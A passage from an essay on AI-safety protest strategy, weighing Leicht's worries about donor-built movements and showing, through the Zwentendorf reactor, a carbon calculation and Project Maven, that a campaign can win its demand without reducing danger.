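Leicht also worries about credibility. In 2025, American senators voted 99 to 1 against a proposed freeze on state AI laws, partly because the opposition looked spontaneous. If wealthy donors had visibly built that opposition, Leicht argues, politicians could have dismissed it as manufactured. Donors who fund both protesters and policy experts also make it easier to blame the experts for a radical flank. Leicht would rather support separate groups with narrow concerns, such as young people or artists.

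This would limit the damage if one group behaved badly, and the data centre campaigns show that narrow local groups can win. But narrow victories might never lead to an international treaty. Leicht's objections therefore seem strongest against a movement that tries to direct detailed policy, and weaker against one that asks governments to negotiate a binding limit and leaves the details to specialists.

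### Winning a demand without reducing the danger

A movement may get what it asked for without making anyone safer. When a campaign against nuclear power stops a reactor, people still need electricity. After Austrian voters rejected the finished nuclear station at Zwentendorf, the country built a coal-fired station nearby, at Dürnrohr. The campaign removed the risk of a nuclear accident at Zwentendorf, but burning coal pollutes the air and warms the climate.

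A one-gigawatt reactor running 90% of the time produces about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year. Coal emits roughly 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so replacing the reactor's output with coal adds about 7 million tonnes a year. Gas would add about half as much. If demand turns out lower than planners expected, as it did around Wyhl, the cancelled reactor may need no replacement.

The value of a tactic therefore depends on two numbers:

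expected change in danger = increase in the chance of winning × change in danger if the campaign wins

Suppose a blockade makes the cancellation of a planned nuclear reactor 30 percentage points more likely, and coal power emitting 7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would replace the reactor. The blockade then adds an expected 2.1 million tonnes a year (0.3 × 7 million). A tactic more likely to stop the reactor would add more. Most researchers who study protest measure only the chance of winning.

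AI campaigns could have the same problem. Google gave up its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after its employees protested. Other contractors, including Palantir, continued the work, so the military still got the technology.

In another of Leicht's examples, a company responds to public pressure by no longer releasing its most advanced models but continues to use them internally. Protesters could reasonably celebrate, since fewer people would be able to misuse the models. But the company could still use them to build more powerful successors, and outsiders would have less chance to notice anything going wrong.
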